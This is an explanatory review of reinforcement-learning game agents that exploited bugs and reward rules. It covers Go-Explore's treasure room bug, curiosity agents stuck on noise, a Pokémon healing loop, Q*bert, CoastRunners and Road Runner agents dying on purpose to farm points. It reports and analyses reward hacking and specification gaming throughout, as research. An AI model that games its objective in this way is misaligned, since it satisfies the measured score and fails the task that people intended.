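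The replacement rule may also have made it harder to reach level 2. A screen with the bug can look the same as one without it, and the archive stores only one state per cell. A state in which the agent has collected 20 extra gems but can't leave can therefore replace a lower-scoring state from which it could have continued. Ecoffet and colleagues did not measure this effect, but they write that the bug affected the runs with shrunken screens more, and only one of these 100 runs solved level 2.

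The search for new cells might also have favoured the bug, because the score appears on the screen and changes with every gem. The effect is probably small. Each of the 88 blocks averages the brightness of about 380 pixels, and one step of brightness corresponds to about 32 on the original 0 to 255 scale. If a new digit turns 15 black pixels white, the average brightness of its block rises by 10, or a third of a step. Most changes to the score would leave the cell the same, although some would push a block into a different brightness step. Ecoffet and colleagues don't report how many cells arose this way, but the replacement rule would have preserved the bug even if none did.

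### Was the archive necessary?

An agent must reach the treasure room to trigger the bug, and ordinary agents rarely get close. None of the algorithms without an exploration bonus that Ecoffet and colleagues compared solved level 1, even with up to 18 times the frames of one Go-Explore search. An agent with an RND bonus solved it in one of ten runs. Ecoffet and colleagues also cite a bonus-driven agent that used the same detailed information about position, rooms and keys as Go-Explore. It scored 12,240 points, while Go-Explore's policies scored over 1.7 million.

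These agents differ from Go-Explore in many ways besides the archive. Mhammedi and Cohan's search is a closer comparison because it also restores saved states, though it has no archive of cells. In one variant, they switched off its novelty signal, an RND error, and chose which copy of the game to clone at random from those still alive. This variant did not complete level 1. They tried eight seeds, and if all eight failed, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is still 31% per run. The random choice also ignores the score, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of novelty. Still, it suggests that restoring states is not enough if the search chooses among them at random.

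Directed exploration was therefore very probably necessary to find the bug within 1.2 billion frames, because it got the agent to the treasure room. The incentive to exploit the bug came from the game's own score, which rewarded it generously. An ordinary agent that started at the room's entrance would probably find the bug and learn to repeat it, particularly if it tended to hold its actions. Nobody has published that test. If such an agent failed, that would mean the archive also mattered after the agent had entered the room.

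### A second bug in the same game

Mhammedi and Cohan found another bug in Montezuma's Revenge in 2026, which they describe as previously undocumented. It occurs in a room with a torch and a rolling skull, in the middle of each level. If the character jumps left from the right-hand rope and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, the key disappears and the player receives points. The key in the first room reappears, so the agent can repeat this indefinitely.

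This bug was more disruptive than the treasure room bug because of how Mhammedi and Cohan's search selects states. Their search ranks states by score and uses novelty only to break ties, and groups of copies that fall behind the leader restart from the leader's state. One group that keeps scoring points with keys can therefore draw the whole search into the same loop, so that it never leaves the level. Go-Explore gives every cell some chance of selection, so a run can continue to explore elsewhere while it collects gems.

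They wrote a detector for the bug. Whenever the agent receives a reward, the program compares a patch of 20 by 20 pixels with stored pictures of the room and checks the last four frames for a jump from the rope. If it finds both the room and the jump, it treats the copy as dead and replaces it with a clone of the best remaining one. Unlike Go-Explore's filter, the detector stops the exploit during the search, but it works only for a bug that the researchers have already seen and understood.

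The available evidence doesn't show whether directed exploration was necessary to find this bug or only sped up the discovery. The jump is short and earns a reward immediately, so an ordinary agent that often carried a key into this room could well learn it. The hard part may be bringing the key there. Mhammedi and Cohan don't report how many runs found the bug, or whether any did so without the novelty signal.

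### Losing a life as a shortcut in Pitfall

In Montezuma's Revenge, a character that loses a life reappears where it entered the room, but in Pitfall it reappears at a fixed position on the left side of the screen. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the fixed position allows a form of teleportation. An agent that enters a room from the right and soon dies continues on the far left, beyond any hazards in the middle. They let Pitfall episodes continue after a lost life so that the search could use this.

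The shortcut is a borderline exploit. The game's designers chose where the character reappears, but they presumably meant losing a life to be a penalty. Go-Explore's archive doesn't account for that penalty, because its cells in Pitfall record only the position and the room, and among routes with equal scores it keeps the shortest. If dying is quicker than crossing the room, a route that loses a life will replace one that doesn't, even though the agent may need that life later.

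Almost any agent that moves around in Pitfall will die this way by accident, but benefiting from it requires directed exploration, because the treasures are far apart and ordinary agents learn to stand still. The archive can store the position on the left and continue the search from there without an immediate reward. Ecoffet and colleagues don't say how many of their best routes used the shortcut, but it does not seem essential for a high score. Mhammedi and Cohan treated every lost life as a failure during both search and training, and their policies still averaged 101,972 points. Go-Explore's best policies averaged 102,571 in 2021, with the help of detailed information about the agent's position.

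### The dispute over deterministic training

*Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) announced the first results before any paper appeared. The only randomness in those tests was the number of idle steps, up to 30, at the start of the game. The announcement led to a debate about whether researchers should let an algorithm restore saved states and search a deterministic game. Most of the agents compared with Go-Explore had faced some randomness throughout training.

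Lehman and colleagues argued that only the final policy has to cope with noise. Robotics researchers usually train in simulators, which they can make deterministic for the search and noisy again afterwards. Requiring noise from the beginning would deprive them of a useful tool. This argument doesn't apply to a robot that has to learn in the real world, where nobody can restore an earlier state. In their 2019 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues accepted that some problems involve noise during training and others only in testing, and that the two deserve separate benchmarks. They limited their claims to problems with noise only in testing, and added sticky actions to their tests.

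A later version, which *First return, then explore* calls policy-based Go-Explore, does not depend on saved states. A neural network learns to travel back to a chosen cell by following the stored route. With cells based on position and room, this version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall. The archive is therefore useful even when the agent has to make its own way back, although this takes more computing than restoring a saved state.

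The choice between deterministic and noisy training affects which exploits a search will keep. In a deterministic game, a trick that works once works every time from the same saved state, even if it depends on a single frame. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a related weakness as the busy-highway problem, in which an agent can cross a busy road by walking through the traffic or by taking a longer route over a bridge. A deterministic search eventually finds a sequence of steps that avoids every car, and this route replaces the one over the bridge. When the cars then arrive at slightly different times during training, no policy can follow the route reliably. Training on several different routes may help, because some of them could use the bridge. However, *First return, then explore* reports that unrepeatable routes were not a major obstacle in its experiments.

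A glitch that depends on exact timing would probably fail under sticky actions, as the route through the traffic did. If the human recipe for the treasure room bug is correct, that bug is much sturdier, because sticky actions make no difference to an agent that is already holding the same direction. Training with noise therefore can't be relied on to remove it. Mhammedi and Cohan trained their final policies with sticky actions, but they still checked for the bug during testing and discarded any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points.

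## What agents rewarded for novelty did in games

Go-Explore kept using the treasure room bug in Montezuma's Revenge because it raised the game's score. A novelty bonus can also lead an agent to repeat actions that earn no points. Researchers have seen such agents linger near hazards, shoot at walls and watch animated water, none of which requires a bug. Among the cases below, only agents playing Pong made the game software malfunction. Agents playing Pokémon Red also exploited a reward rule that the researchers had written.

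### The RND bonus

RND uses two neural networks, each of which turns a game screen into a list of numbers. The target network gets random weights at the start and never changes. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens that the agent meets. If f(x) is the target's output for screen x and f̂(x) is the predictor's, the bonus is the sum of the squared differences:

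i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

If the target outputs (0.4, −0.2) for a screen in a new room and the predictor outputs (0.1, 0.2), the bonus is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After training on many similar screens, the predictor might output (0.39, −0.19), which reduces the bonus to 0.0002.

The prediction error is useful, even though the target's numbers are meaningless in themselves, because a network usually predicts worse on inputs that differ from those it trained on. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on many images of handwritten zeros and a varying number of images of another digit. The predictor's error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

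A large bonus doesn't always mean that the agent has found something new. *How to Break Your Random Network Distillation*, an essay about failures of the method (RND), describes a programming mistake that reset the target network every episode, which raised the bonus because the predictor had to start learning again each time. The bonus can also disappear over time as the predictor adapts, which *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists as a serious drawback of RND.

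### Two value estimates and the risk of deliberate restarts

Burda and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time. It relies on an estimate of the total reward an agent can still expect from a given state, called the state's value. The RND agent estimates one value for the game's reward, V_E, and another for the bonus, V_I, and adds them together:

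V = V_E + V_I.

Separate estimates let the researchers give each kind of reward its own discount factor γ. A reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its size. In the main comparisons, γ was 0.999 for the game's reward and 0.99 for the bonus, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 90% of its size if it comes from the game and 37% if it is a bonus.

V_E ignores everything after "game over", while V_I includes bonuses from later games. Burda and colleagues explain why with the example of a player who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If she fails, she only has to play through the beginning again, but she might not take the risk if a game over ended all her future rewards. An agent whose bonus carries over between games therefore has less reason to avoid danger.

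Burda and colleagues warn that if the game's reward carried over in the same way, an agent could exploit it by collecting a reward near the start, deliberately losing the game and repeating this forever. Suppose the reward is 1 point and each cycle takes 200 steps. With γ = 0.999, the agent would value this strategy at 1 + 0.82 + 0.67 + … = 5.5 points, compared with 1 point if the estimate stopped at the end of the game.

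A mistake in the researchers' own code once created these conditions. OpenAI's blog post about RND says the code accidentally set an array to zero, which made it treat the game's reward as continuing across games. The developers noticed only because V_E looked suspiciously periodic. OpenAI doesn't say whether any agent had started to lose on purpose. If one had, it would have done so for the game's score, and the novelty bonus would have mattered only as the reason for having two kinds of value estimate.

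### RND in Montezuma's Revenge

Most of the RND experiments ran 128 copies of a game in parallel, for a total of 1.97 billion frames. The researchers used sticky actions throughout, with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action.

Some agents trained on the novelty bonus alone, without the game's score. One run found 21 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, and four of the five runs with the same settings reached a best score of 6,700. The agents scored points because keys and doors lead to new rooms. Once they had used an object many times, they had no incentive to use it again, so their scores were not consistently high.

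With both kinds of reward, the agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus. Another experiment used only 32 copies of the game but made many more updates to the network. According to OpenAI, one of the ten runs found all 24 rooms and passed level 1, with a best score of 17,500. This run passed the level only once, according to the paper. An experiment with 1,024 copies had a higher average score of about 10,000, and each of its nine runs found between 20 and 22 rooms.

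Neither the paper nor the blog post reports a bug in the game. The agents had little chance to find the treasure room bug because they seldom reached the end of the level. Level 1 has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. The last two doors block the final room, so a player has to save two keys for them by leaving two easier doors closed, even though opening those would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans of this length. They analysed behaviour by watching the agents, so they could easily have missed a bug that occurred rarely and left no lasting change in the policy.

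### Agents that kept playing near skulls and lasers

Once an RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that dangerous states are hard to reach and so make up a small share of the agent's experience, which keeps the predictor's error high. This fits a record of the bonus over one episode, in which many of the peaks occurred when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. The agent also counts bonuses it could earn after a game over, which probably contributes.

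The bonus very probably led the agent to keep jumping over skulls. Ordinary agents can also jump over a skull, which they must do to get the first key, but jumping back over it earns no points. An agent that had run out of things to do might also linger near a skull, but it would have no reason to keep jumping skilfully enough to survive. Burda and colleagues did not turn off the bonus to see whether the habit faded, or report how often it occurred.

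The skull moves as its designers intended and the agent gains only a novelty bonus, so this behaviour isn't an exploit that breaks the game. It matters for attribution because an agent that behaves this way spends much of its time in unusual situations, where it may trigger bugs that a cautious player would miss.

### Prediction-error curiosity in Pong and Bowling

An older kind of bonus rewards an agent when it fails to predict what happens next. Let φ(x) be a short numerical summary of the current screen x, and g(x, a) the agent's prediction of the summary that will follow action a. If the next screen is x′, the reward is

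r = ‖g(x, a) − φ(x′)‖².

This method, often called curiosity, trains the predictor to forecast what comes next, whereas RND trains it to output a fixed property of the current screen.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with novelty as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They withheld both the score and the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal a lot about the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent that gets one point for every step it stays alive will achieve a high score. Even without this information, the agents outscored random play in roughly 70% of the Atari games. They tended to avoid dying, because dying returned them to opening screens they could already predict. In Super Mario Bros., they discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses, all of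 which the designers had put there for players to find.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle to return a ball. Against the computer opponent, the curious agent's games became longer while its score levelled off. The researchers conclude that it was maximising the number of bounces instead of the score. When the agent controlled both paddles, its rallies eventually became so long that the emulator broke. After a certain number of steps, the background began to cycle randomly through colours and the game stopped responding to the agent's actions.

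Burda and colleagues describe this as a limit of the emulator but do not trace it to a particular fault, and it may not be a fault at all. Programmers of Atari 2600 games often made the colours cycle when a console was left running, to protect the television screen. If Pong does this, the agent ran into an intended feature of the game. Running the same sequence of actions on an original console would help settle the question.

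Curiosity led the agents to keep rallies going, and the game broke down because the rallies lasted so long. An agent trained to win has an incentive to end rallies, because the game ends when one side reaches 21 points. But an agent rewarded for every step that the game continues would very likely reach the same limit, as would a simple program that never misses the ball.

It is less clear whether the breakdown itself attracted the agent. Random colours are hard to predict, so they might have earned it a large bonus, but the researchers report that the change of colours made the policy collapse. This suggests that the agent reached the breakdown by accident and had not learned to exploit it.

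OpenAI reports that in Bowling, the curious agent played better than agents trained directly on the game's reward. Its researchers think the flashing scoreboard after a strike attracted the agent. However, the agents trained on the game's reward received a clipped version of it. Clipping typically reduces every positive reward to at most 1, so a strike may have been worth no more to them than a single pin.

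The scoreboard explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test by covering that part of the screen and training the agent again. If the strikes disappeared, the flashing was the reason for them. There was no bug in either case, and because strikes also score well, nobody looking only at the final score would have noticed anything unusual.

### The noisy-TV problem

An agent that seeks prediction errors can get stuck on anything random. The usual example is a television that shows a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. Even after the agent has learned every channel, it can't predict which one will come next.

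Suppose the television has two channels with summaries 0 and 1, and each appears half the time. The best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the agent earns 0.25 per press forever. The reward for a new room, by contrast, shrinks as the agent learns to predict what it will see there. RND avoids the problem in this example because the target network always gives the same output for the same channel. Once the predictor has learned both outputs, its errors are close to zero regardless of the order in which the channels appear.

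In the curiosity study, Burda and colleagues saw no sign of this problem in their games, so they built a nine-room maze to demonstrate it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned 1 point for reaching it. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while those also rewarded for curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel, the curious agents learned much more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal consistently.

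The problem soon appeared in a real game, Montezuma's Revenge. The RND paper trained an otherwise identical agent with a prediction-error bonus, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The randomness came from sticky actions, which means that the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. At the edge of a room, the agent couldn't know whether its next action would take it into the neighbouring room. Similar behaviour appeared in Private Eye and Pitfall. The table gives the average final scores in three of the games tested.

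| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 |
| PPO with a prediction-error bonus | 400 | 33 | 1,712 |

This is one of the better controlled cases in the literature, since the RND agent faced the same sticky actions and scored about 20 times as much in Montezuma's Revenge. The prediction-error bonus rewarded the agent for crossing back and forth between two rooms, which takes no special exploration to discover, and the agent did worse than one with no bonus. The flaw was the combination of the bonus with sticky actions. In Venture, where the researchers did not report such a loop, the same bonus was nearly as useful as RND.

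### Shooting at walls

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) came across similar behaviour without setting a deliberate trap like the television in the maze. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, they trained agents to find goals in randomly generated 3D mazes, using the environments' standard nine actions. Eight move or turn the agent, and the ninth fires a gadget that has no use in the task. An agent with ICM, a form of prediction-error curiosity, learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition.

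Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) explain in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent could in theory learn to predict the marks it leaves on a wall with the gadget, but that this apparently requires more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. An agent's limited ability to predict can therefore cause the same trouble as the television's randomness, even if the gadget isn't random.

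Savinov and colleagues compared ICM with their own bonus, which depends on how hard a view is to reach. During each episode the agent stores views in a memory, and a neural network estimates whether the current view is within a few steps of the stored ones. Only views that are further away earn a substantial bonus. Firing at a wall changes the picture, but the agent earns little for it because the new view is only one step from the old one.

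The table shows results for a task with goals and for mazes with no reward. Each goal is worth 10 points and is always in a different room from the starting point. For the mazes with no reward, the figures measure how much of the floor each agent covered. Every figure is an average over 30 runs.

| Agent | Points for distant goals | Area covered | Area covered without the firing action |
|---|---|---|---|
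| PPO without a bonus | 8.6 | 191 | 217 |
| PPO with ICM | 11.2 | 72 | 87 |
| PPO with the reachability bonus | 24.7 | 475 | 492 |

In the mazes without reward, the ICM agent covered less than half as much ground as an agent with no bonus. Taking away the firing action, which had been one source of prediction error, barely helped. The agent was still rewarded for prediction error, and it now tended to get stuck close to walls with varied textures, perhaps because small movements there change the view the most.

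The agent didn't need ICM to discover firing, because every agent can fire from the first step and one that picks its actions at random does so about once in nine steps. ICM gave the agent a reason to keep firing. When the reachability bonus replaced ICM, the persistent firing disappeared although the mazes and the learning algorithm stayed the same, which is strong evidence that ICM sustained it. When goals were present, the ICM agent still scored slightly more than the agent without a bonus, though the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

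### Animated scenery in Pokémon Red

Peter Whidden trained agents to play Pokémon Red, a Game Boy role-playing game in which the player explores towns and caves and catches creatures to use in battles. He presented the results in a video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, an agent earned a point whenever the screen looked noticeably different from what it had seen before. This encouraged agents to leave the first town and travel on, but it also led some to stand still and watch the water. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* places this in Pallet Town, where the game begins, in an area with animated water, grass and characters who walk back and forth.

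Small animations can combine into many different screens. Suppose the water has 8 animation frames and two characters can each stand in 10 places. An agent that doesn't move could see up to 8 × 10 × 10 = 800 screens. Unlike the random television, the scenery would eventually run out of new combinations, though old ones would count as new again if the program cleared its record of past screens.

The novelty reward led the agent to stay by the water in this case too. Any agent will pass the water early in the game, and the game's own goals give it no reason to stay there. But the pixel-based rule counted a ripple as the same kind of discovery as a new town.

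### What happened when researchers changed the Pokémon rewards

*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, including Whidden, 2025) bases the novelty bonus on the map instead of the screen. The agent earns 0.005 points for each new map position it visits in an episode, so ripples earn nothing. It also earns 2 points for each completed event, such as an important battle or a step in the story, and further rewards for healing and for raising its creatures' levels. The researchers ran each experiment five times, and three of the experiments differ only in the size of the reward for new positions.

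| Reward per new position | Positions visited | Defeated the first gym leader | Reached Cerulean City |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.005 | 4,275 | 99% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 3,284 | 4% | 0% |

Without the bonus, the agents hardly left their starting area. With ten times the normal bonus, they explored almost exclusively and avoided battles and menus, which use up steps. An event earned the same reward as 400 new positions at the normal setting but only 40 at the higher one. Even so, the agents with the larger bonus visited fewer positions, probably because each event extends the episode by 2,048 steps and the agents with the normal bonus completed about 35 more events. Battles also open new areas, so an agent that skips them runs out of places to explore.

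The same experiments produced an exploit unrelated to novelty. The healing rule adds 2.5 points times the fraction of health a creature regains, but subtracts nothing when the creature loses health. The agent therefore gains 1.25 points each time a creature loses half its health and recovers it.

In Pokémon, agents that started with Bulbasaur learned to collect healing rewards repeatedly in a cave called Mt. Moon. They fought wild Zubat using a move that restores Bulbasaur's health. The Zubat also healed themselves, so the battles were almost endless and the agents kept earning rewards. Just before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a healing centre for another reward. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for agents that started with Squirtle, and none of them reached Cerulean City. Without the healing reward, 26% reached the city.

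The moves worked as the game's designers intended. The flaw was in the researchers' rule, which also gave the agents an incentive to exploit it. But the novelty bonus probably made the discovery possible, because Mt. Moon lies beyond the first gym and the agents without a navigation reward visited only 35 positions on average. The evidence is imperfect, since those agents began with Squirtle and five failures in five runs would be consistent with a success rate of up to 45% per run. Still, those agents barely left their starting area and got nowhere near the cave, so the bonus was most plausibly necessary to reach it within the budget.

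In several other experiments, at least one run in five found an easier version near Pallet Town, where agents fought wild creatures and went to the player's mother for healing. This version requires a much shorter walk, so ordinary training might find it too. The agents without a navigation reward recorded no healing, but the Squirtle agents with the normal bonus also tended to avoid healing exploits. The comparison doesn't show whether the bonus was needed, so the verdict for this version is "cannot tell".

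Pokémon Red's random numbers can also be exploited, because the player's button presses influence them. An agent that repeats its inputs exactly gets the same encounters and battle results. Human speedrunners use this trick, and Whidden's video has a chapter called "RNG manipulation" (RNG stands for random number generator). Pleines and colleagues say only that a trained agent could use it, for instance to catch a strong creature at the first attempt. If an agent did learn the trick, the rewards for stronger creatures and completed events would be enough to explain why. Random button presses at the start of each episode would make it harder to learn, much as sticky actions do in Atari games.

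Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that agents in this game still often get stuck in loops of actions, open menus over and over, or wander without making progress. Their training system includes several mechanisms against loops and menu spam, and its agents attempt only the first tasks of the game. An agent may loop because it has found a reward it can collect repeatedly, as in the cave, or only because its policy has settled on a few actions too early. Logging the reward earned in each pass through the loop, with the novelty bonus listed separately, would distinguish these two causes.

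## Game exploits found without a search for novelty

Agents with neither a novelty bonus nor an archive have also found exploits. In most of these cases, the agent came close to the trigger by pursuing points and earned more points as soon as it used the exploit. In one case, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge reached parts of the game that ordinary training seldom reaches, with the help of a recording of a human player.

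### Q\*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changes the colour of each cube by landing on it, and avoids enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained agents to play it with a simple evolution strategy, a type of algorithm from the 1970s.

The algorithm keeps one neural network with about 1.7 million weights. In each round it makes 798 copies, adds random noise to the weights of each and lets each copy play one episode. It then ranks the copies by score and moves the original network towards the best 50. If θ is the list of weights, σ the size of the noise and ε_j the random numbers behind the copy in place j, the update is

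θ_new = θ + σ(w_1ε_1 + w_2ε_2 + … + w_50ε_50),

where w_j falls from about 0.08 for the best copy to almost zero for the fiftieth. The algorithm keeps no record of which states or behaviours are new. The noise in the weights is its only source of variation during play, because each network always takes the action it rates highest.

One agent found a bug by completing the first level and then jumping from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The platforms blink, the game doesn't advance to the second level, and the score climbs to almost 1 million before the episode reaches its time limit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, reports a previous record of around 24,000.

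The table compares the basic algorithm with a more elaborate evolution strategy from OpenAI. Each algorithm had three training runs. Each figure is one run's average over 30 test games, with the best run first. The early test took place after 2 hours or 1 billion frames, whichever came first, and the final test after 10 hours on 400 processors.

| Algorithm | Early test | Final test |
|---|---|---|
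| Basic evolution strategy | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |

Only one of the three runs has an average score high enough to include games that used the bug. Even that run's network scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. One success in three runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tried other settings but don't report whether those runs found the bug.

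The bug probably had to raise the scores of many copies over several rounds, rather than in a single lucky game, to establish the exploit. The algorithm ranks the copies by score, so a score of a million counts no more than any other first place, and the winning copy contributes only about 8% of its noise to the next network.

BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reports that no human player is believed to have found the trick, but players in a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018) disagree. One recalls running into the bug years before and thinks it depends on moving the joystick during the end-of-level bonus while an enemy is still on the board. Another reports reproducing it on a real console by following the agent's route, pausing for a split second when the level ends, and then moving. These informal accounts suggest that the flaw is in the game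 program, not the emulator.

The agent found this exploit without directed exploration. If the players are right, the trigger is short and begins at the end of the first level, which the agent already reaches by pursuing a higher score. Most people probably stop playing during the bonus count, but the network keeps choosing a move every four frames.

The same algorithm found another way to collect points in Q\*bert. The agent waits until an enemy is next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies. This earns the agent enough points to replace the lost life, and it repeats the cycle. This was possible because the researchers let episodes continue after a lost life.

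In Seaquest, by contrast, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. This scores much better than random play, and the researchers believe the algorithm has difficulty escaping such a solution. The agent could easily have missed a bug that required it to surface first.

### Loops and shortcuts that raise the score

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. The game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

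DeepMind (2020) uses this case to illustrate shaping rewards, which reward an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that each reward equals the change in some value assigned to the agent's state. If that value is the agent's distance along the track, moving forward 50 metres earns 50 points and moving back 50 metres loses them, so a full circle earns nothing (ignoring any discount for later rewards). The targets in CoastRunners, however, gave points on every lap of the lagoon. According to OpenAI, they were part of the game's own scoring, so the mistake was to assume that the score measured success in the race.

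The agent still had to find the lagoon, but from there it could improve its circle gradually, since better timing let it hit more targets. OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm or say how many runs found the loop. It mentions no novelty bonus, and the score is enough to explain why the agent kept circling, so directed exploration probably played no part.

In Road Runner, another Atari game, several agents have learned to die on purpose. *Trial without Error* (2017) explains that dying at a precise time makes the agent repeat part of level 1, where it scores more points than on level 2. The exploit works only because agents take a long time to master level 2, so an agent that explored level 2 more thoroughly might abandon it. The researchers tried to prevent these deaths with a program that blocks dangerous actions, but warn that the agent may find ways of dying through random exploration that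 the program doesn't detect.

A reward for progress can also lead an agent to exploit a fault in the game. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), an announcement of a competition based on Sonic the Hedgehog, describes an agent trained with PPO that slipped through the walls of a level to move right and score more. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* adds that this happened in the game's water zones. An agent that earns points by moving right will often press against walls, so it has many chances to find a gap. OpenAI gives no success rate. It also offered contestants recordings of human play, which they could use to start agents partway through a level, but it doesn't say whether this agent used them.

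While preparing a library of more than 1,000 games, OpenAI found numerous agents that collected points in loops. *Gym Retro* (2018) shows two of them, in Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance. It also reports that algorithms such as PPO do very well when rewards are frequent and the difficulty is reacting quickly, but struggle when rewards are sparse or the game requires planning more than a few seconds ahead. Ordinary training should have the same strengths and weaknesses at finding exploits.

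### The reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge

Although Montezuma's Revenge is a difficult game, Salimans and Chen's agent discovered the reappearing key without a novelty bonus. They trained it with PPO and an entropy term, so its actions varied only through sampling from the policy. However, they started its episodes at unusual points in the game.

Salimans and Chen recorded one game of about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. At first, every training episode started near the end of this recording. Whenever at least 20% of the attempts matched or beat the human score for the rest of the game, the algorithm moved the starting point slightly earlier, until the agent was playing from the beginning. The agent maximised the score and didn't have to follow the human route.

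The trained agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recording. It collected more diamonds, and almost nine minutes into the game (4:25 in a double-speed video), it used a key that had reappeared. The key let it continue by a different route from the human player's.

An extra key is valuable because the player must save two keys for the end of level 1. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), passing the level takes at least three of its four keys, which means visiting at least 15 of the 24 rooms. A key that returns can replace one used to open a door early.

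*Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, the page that accompanies the code, attributes the key's return to an emulator flaw, whereas the paper calls it a feature of the game. Mhammedi and Cohan write that the key in the first room returns periodically after a delay, but they cite Salimans and Chen for this. A regular delay looks more like a timer written by the game's programmers than an emulator fault. If so, the agent found an unfamiliar rule, not an exploit. A test on an original console could rule out an emulator fault.

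### What the restarts replaced

Salimans and Chen's recording served much the same purpose as the archive in Go-Explore. It gave the software a series of states deep in the game to return to, so the agent needed only short stretches of random variation around them. This suggests that access to distant states matters more than the novelty bonus, which is one way of reaching them. Bellemare and colleagues' agent trained without a bonus had seen only two rooms after 50 million frames, while the one trained with a bonus had seen 15.

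The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Salimans and Chen used about 50 billion frames, a thousand times as many, and trained the same agent from the start of the game for comparison only in their toy problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, some runs failed, and the successful one had to be restarted from a checkpoint halfway through training. Because training occupied 128 graphics processors for two weeks, they couldn't measure how consistent the results were.

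They also don't say which key reappeared. If it was the one in the first room, an ordinary agent might see it return just by staying alive nearby long enough. The restarts would then have mattered mainly because they put the agent at a point where enough time had passed and another key opened up a better route.

Access to distant states is also not enough by itself, because an agent needs useful starting points and a way to connect them. Hosu and Rebedea had already started agents from saved points in human games, in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016). They didn't move the starting point gradually backwards, a step Salimans and Chen found vital for getting any benefit from the recording. Mhammedi and Cohan's search failed to complete level 1 when it chose at random which copy of the game to restore.

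The agent in this experiment didn't need a search for novelty, partly because a person had already explored the game and found the starting points. The method also favours discoveries near the recorded route. An archive isn't tied to such a route and can spread into rooms that the player never entered.

The recording's score of 71,500 suggests that it passed through at least one treasure room, so some training episodes probably started there. But the agent doesn't seem to have exploited the treasure room bug. It scored only 3,000 points more than the recording, the value of three gems, and the paper doesn't mention an unlimited supply of them. Perhaps reaching the room wasn't enough to trigger the bug because, unlike Go-Explore's random actions, this agent had no built-in tendency to hold a direction. Salimans and Chen don't report how the agent behaved in the room, so this is a guess.

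### Can these cases be compared with Go-Explore?

The agents in Q\*bert and CoastRunners found different flaws from the one Go-Explore found in Montezuma's Revenge. Their success shows that undirected search can find exploits, including real bugs, but not that it finds them as often as directed exploration does. A bug just after the first level of Q\*bert is much easier to find than one at the end of a maze with sparse rewards.

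Counting published cases wouldn't settle the matter, because they are a selected sample. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that reinforcement learning agents routinely find exploits and loopholes in reward functions, yet 16 of the 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour they collected had not been formally documented before.

Exploits still appear in recent work where novelty is not the stated goal. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) describes a simulated racing car that learned to jerk its steering rapidly from side to side. The physics engine let the steering switch instantly between its limits, so the movement had no drawback. The researchers added a penalty for these oscillations, which eliminated the weaving on a physical car without harming its cornering.

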